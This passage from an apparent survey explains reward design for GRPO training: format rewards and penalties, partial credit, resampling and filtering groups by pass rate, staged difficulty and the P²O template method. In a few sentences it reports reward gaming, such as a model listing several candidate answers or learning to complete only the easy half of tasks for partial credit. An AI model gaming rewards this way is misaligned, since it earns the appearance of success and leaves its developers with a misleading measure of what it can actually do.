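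A lenient parser for the *answer* makes the correctness reward easier to earn, but the model may then stop using the tags, as the half-billion-parameter model did. A parser that accepts the right number anywhere in a response also rewards the model for listing several candidates. Taking only the last number prevents most of this.

### Removing the format reward

Dropping the format reward removes its competition with the correctness reward, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* improved all ten of its models with that reward alone. Three ablations show when dropping the format reward is a mistake.

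Tool use is the clearest case. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated applications in which an agent completes tasks by calling tools. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a task, 0.1 for partly completing it and 0 for any other valid attempt. A format error ended the attempt with a reward of −1. These errors included leaving out the reasoning, calling a tool that did not exist and passing arguments that did not fit the tool.

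With this penalty, the error rate quickly fell to a low level, and the average attempt took about 27% less time. Without it, more than 20% of the agent's output still had format errors after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Format matters more here than in mathematics because a malformed call does nothing.

Penalising format errors has the same effect in GRPO as rewarding correct format. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and an invalid attempt then earns 0, a valid failure 1 and a success 2. Format and correctness each add 1, the same equal weighting that led FrameThinker's video model to guess immediately. The agents were probably less likely to learn that shortcut, because an attempt that changes nothing in the application rarely completes a task, whereas a guess about a video is sometimes right.

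The penalty had a side effect on the 8-billion-parameter agent, whose score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on a test of whether a model can tell that none of its tools fits a request. The smaller and larger agents' scores barely changed. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect the format rules caused the drop, because they always encouraged a tool call and penalised refusals.

Results for the judge models were mixed (last row of the earlier table). Removing the format reward made the judge easier to mislead and lowered its JudgeBench score by 6.8 points, but raised its scores by 2.7 points on RMB and 1.6 on RM-Bench. Zhou and colleagues think the judge began to skip its reasoning once nothing rewarded the structure. The warm-up had already taught the format, which may be why the overall effect was modest.

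*PrAg-PO* used format rewards for a different purpose. Lu, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates, several of which asked for a particular layout, such as a separate block for checking the answer. All responses in a group shared one template. With a format reward for each template, accuracy kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. With the same templates but only a correctness reward, the model did not follow the layout instructions, wrote every answer in the same free form and collapsed at about 1,500 steps. The format rewards seem to have delayed collapse by keeping the responses varied, although the model could still collapse with long enough training.

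The design of the format reward also mattered. Lu, Huang and colleagues found that adding up points for each required element often worked best, and that more complicated rules could lower accuracy. One rule gave no format reward if 70 or more characters followed the final boxed answer. They meant it to stop the model from rambling after its answer, but training with this rule collapsed early. They give no figures for this run and do not isolate the cause. An ordinary closing sentence can exceed the limit, so the rule may have penalised many good solutions. The stricter format in *Ring-Zero* addressed the same kind of rambling by requiring a proper end to the response, which a good solution can always provide.

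### Partial credit for correctness

On hard tasks, partial credit can give GRPO different rewards to compare even when no response fully succeeds. Agent World Model gives a reward of 0.1 for a partly completed task. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even this small reward can produce a large advantage. The table shows the advantages in three invented groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Complete | Partly complete | Valid failure | Format error |
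|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 partly complete, 6 failures | – | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| 1 complete, 2 partly complete, 5 failures | +2.62 | −0.15 | −0.46 | – |
| 2 partly complete, 5 failures, 1 format error | – | +0.58 | +0.29 | −2.63 |

In the first group, 0.1 works as well as any other positive value. In the second group, a complete solution pushes the partial ones below average, so the agent does not learn to stop halfway. In the third group, a single −1 shrinks the gap in advantage between partial success and failure from 2.31 to 0.29 and gives even the failures a positive advantage, which is why format errors should become rare first.

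The first group is also where a model can exploit partial credit. If an agent never completes a task, it gets the largest available advantage by finishing the easy half, and it may learn to do only that. The risk is greater when the partial score is a subjective judgment, as in the run by Tan and colleagues that collapsed when a language model scored the reasoning.

Finer scores are also harder to assign consistently. Wang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge the same 100 attempts five times each. When it only had to decide whether the task was complete, it gave the same verdict all five times for 90.8% of the attempts. With four categories, including partial completion, this fell to 82.7%. Counting passed test cases or matching parameters, as Qian and colleagues did, avoids this inconsistency.

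### Resampling silent groups

Another approach changes which groups the model trains on and leaves the reward unchanged. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a step called dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. On the Big-Math problems, where an estimated 44% of groups of eight would be discarded, this requires sampling about 1.8 groups for every one kept. At a solve rate of 2%, it requires nearly seven.

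A developer who also rewards format should apply this test to correctness alone. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but four have the tags, a test on the total reward would keep the group, even though that group trains only the format. Testing correctness alone removes such groups.

The gains from this step alone are uncertain. *P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 difficult problems from DeepMath. Average accuracy on six tests was 54.8% with ordinary GRPO and 51.6% with DAPO. The DAPO run also used a higher clipping limit and a different way of averaging over tokens, so dynamic sampling may not explain the lower score. More rollouts per problem did not help either, as accuracy was 54.8% with six, 54.9% with eight and 54.7% with twelve.

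### Filtering by pass rate

A stricter filter also drops groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Suppose the filter keeps only groups with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. With eight rollouts, it keeps groups with three, four or five correct answers, whose pass rates are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. If six problems get 0, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 8 correct answers, only the problems with 3 and 4 correct answers stay in the batch.

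How often a problem passes depends on the model's true solve rate:

| True solve rate | Groups with any mix of right and wrong | Groups with 3 to 5 correct | Rollouts per group with 3 to 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 71% | 11 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 20% | 40 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 4% | 210 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.04% | about 19,000 |

In practice, the sampler moves on to another problem instead of retrying one thousands of times, so the hardest problems drop out of training. Even a problem with an ideal solve rate of 50% fails the filter by chance 29% of the time.

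For a run with two rewards, the filter limits the influence of format. A pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the correctness reward has one of at least 0.48 in groups that pass the filter, which have three to five correct answers out of eight. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, format therefore has at most 1.03 times the influence of correctness in these groups, compared with up to 1.5 times in a group with one correct answer. The filter also caps the size of an advantage based only on correctness at 1.29, compared with 2.65 for a lone correct answer. This reduces the reinforcement of lucky guesses, but rare, genuine solutions to hard problems get no reinforcement at all.

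Bae and colleagues tested such filters with 16 rollouts per problem. They trained on the sum of accuracy, format and language rewards but filtered on accuracy alone. The sampler kept drawing problems until 16 had passed the filter, so the batch size stayed constant. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Groups kept | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO, supervised training only | 20.2% | 37.3% |
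| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Any mix of right and wrong | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| Pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% | – |
| Pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% | – |
| Pass rate from 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| Pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% | – |
| All except all-wrong groups | 24.9% | – |
| All except all-right groups | 24.2% | – |

(The paper prints 27.3% for the smaller model in the third row, but its five scores average 28.1%.)

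Moderate filtering gained 3.8 points on the smaller model and 2.2 on the larger. In the last two rows, dropping one kind of silent group lowered accuracy, while dropping both kinds raised it. Nothing in how GRPO works predicts that pattern, so differences of one or two points between rows may be noise. Plain GRPO did not collapse in these runs either, so the results are evidence of better learning but don't show that filtering prevents collapse.

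Filtering problems by the current model's answers also worked better than choosing them in advance. Selecting or ordering the problems before training brought the smaller model to between 26.3% and 28.4%. On MATH500, the 0.3 to 0.7 filter helped mainly on medium-difficulty problems. Accuracy rose by about eight points at levels 3 and 4 out of 5, but only from 30.6% to 32.1% at level 5.

With the strictest filter, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many updates, but the filter discarded so many groups that training took longer overall.

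Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for problems near a 50% solve rate. They consider the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, and derive a lower bound on how far the starting policy is from it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{init}}\,\|\,\pi^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The bound is largest at *p* = 0.5, but its derivation assumes that β is much larger than 1, and GRPO runs use far smaller values. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the exact expression gives a distance of 11.8 at a 50% solve rate and 20.8 at 4%, which would favour hard problems. However, that distance measures how much there is to learn, and the model can learn little of it from a few rollouts on a hard problem. The support for filtering therefore comes from the number of informative groups and from the experiments.

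### Moving to harder problems in stages

As the model improves, problems move in and out of any difficulty range. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on them. Of those that started with a pass rate between 0.375 and 0.625, only 21% were still in that range at the end.

They then compared staying in this medium range with moving gradually to harder problems. The staged run began with problems that the model solved five to seven times out of eight, then moved to ranges of four to six, three to five, two to four, and one to three. It moved to the next range when 100 further updates brought no real improvement on a separate set of problems. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test, averaged over three random seeds.

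| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% ± 0.3 |
| Easy-to-hard order, fixed in advance | 65.2% ± 0.2 |
| Always three to five correct out of eight | 64.5% ± 0.2 |
| Staged, best checkpoint at two to four correct | 65.9% ± 0.8 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at one to three correct | 64.1% ± 0.5 |

Moving to moderately hard problems helped, but going one stage further reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.2 points in all three runs and cancelled the gain. The loss may have come from groups with only one to three correct answers, where each correct answer, even a lucky one, receives a large advantage. Longer training could also have contributed.

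Staging beat ordinary GRPO by only 1.5 points and the fixed easy-to-hard order, which needs no filtering during training, by only 0.7. The comparison somewhat favored the other methods, because Li, Chen and Lu reported the best test score those methods reached at any point but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at test scores.

Always training on groups with three to five correct answers out of eight made no difference here, although nearly the same filter gave Bae and colleagues their best results. The untrained model already solved about 66% of the GSM8K problems on average, so ordinary GRPO had plenty of groups with both correct and incorrect answers to learn from. Filtering probably helps more when the training problems are hard for the model.

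### Prompt templates for problems the model fails

All these filters discard problems that the model almost never solves, and there can be many such problems. In Agent World Model, the agents never completed 24% to 28% of their training tasks. Lu, Zhang and colleagues instead try to make such problems solvable with P²O, a method that counts a problem as hard if at most one of its six rollouts succeeds. A search program writes and tests extra instructions for these hard problems, keeps the ones that lead to more correct answers, and adds them to the prompts in the next round of training.

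If a template raises the solve rate from 2% to 20%, the share of groups of six responses with both right and wrong answers rises from 11% to 74%. GRPO then updates the model as if it had written those responses to the original question, without the template, so the model learns to solve the problem unaided. The update skips any token whose probability changes too much when the template is removed, and the run without this safeguard eventually collapsed.

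On the DeepMath problems, the method produced by far the largest gains of any in this section:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 47.0% |
| GRPO, six rollouts | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| P²O, model improves its own templates | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| P²O, stronger model improves the templates | 58.5% | 63.4% |

The search for templates used about two extra rollouts per training problem in each pass through the data. GRPO with eight rollouts had the same sampling budget and reached only 54.9% on the smaller model, so extra sampling alone does not explain the gain. The quality of the search also seems to matter, since accuracy was 50.4%, lower than with ordinary GRPO, when the model revised its instructions only once for each hard problem.
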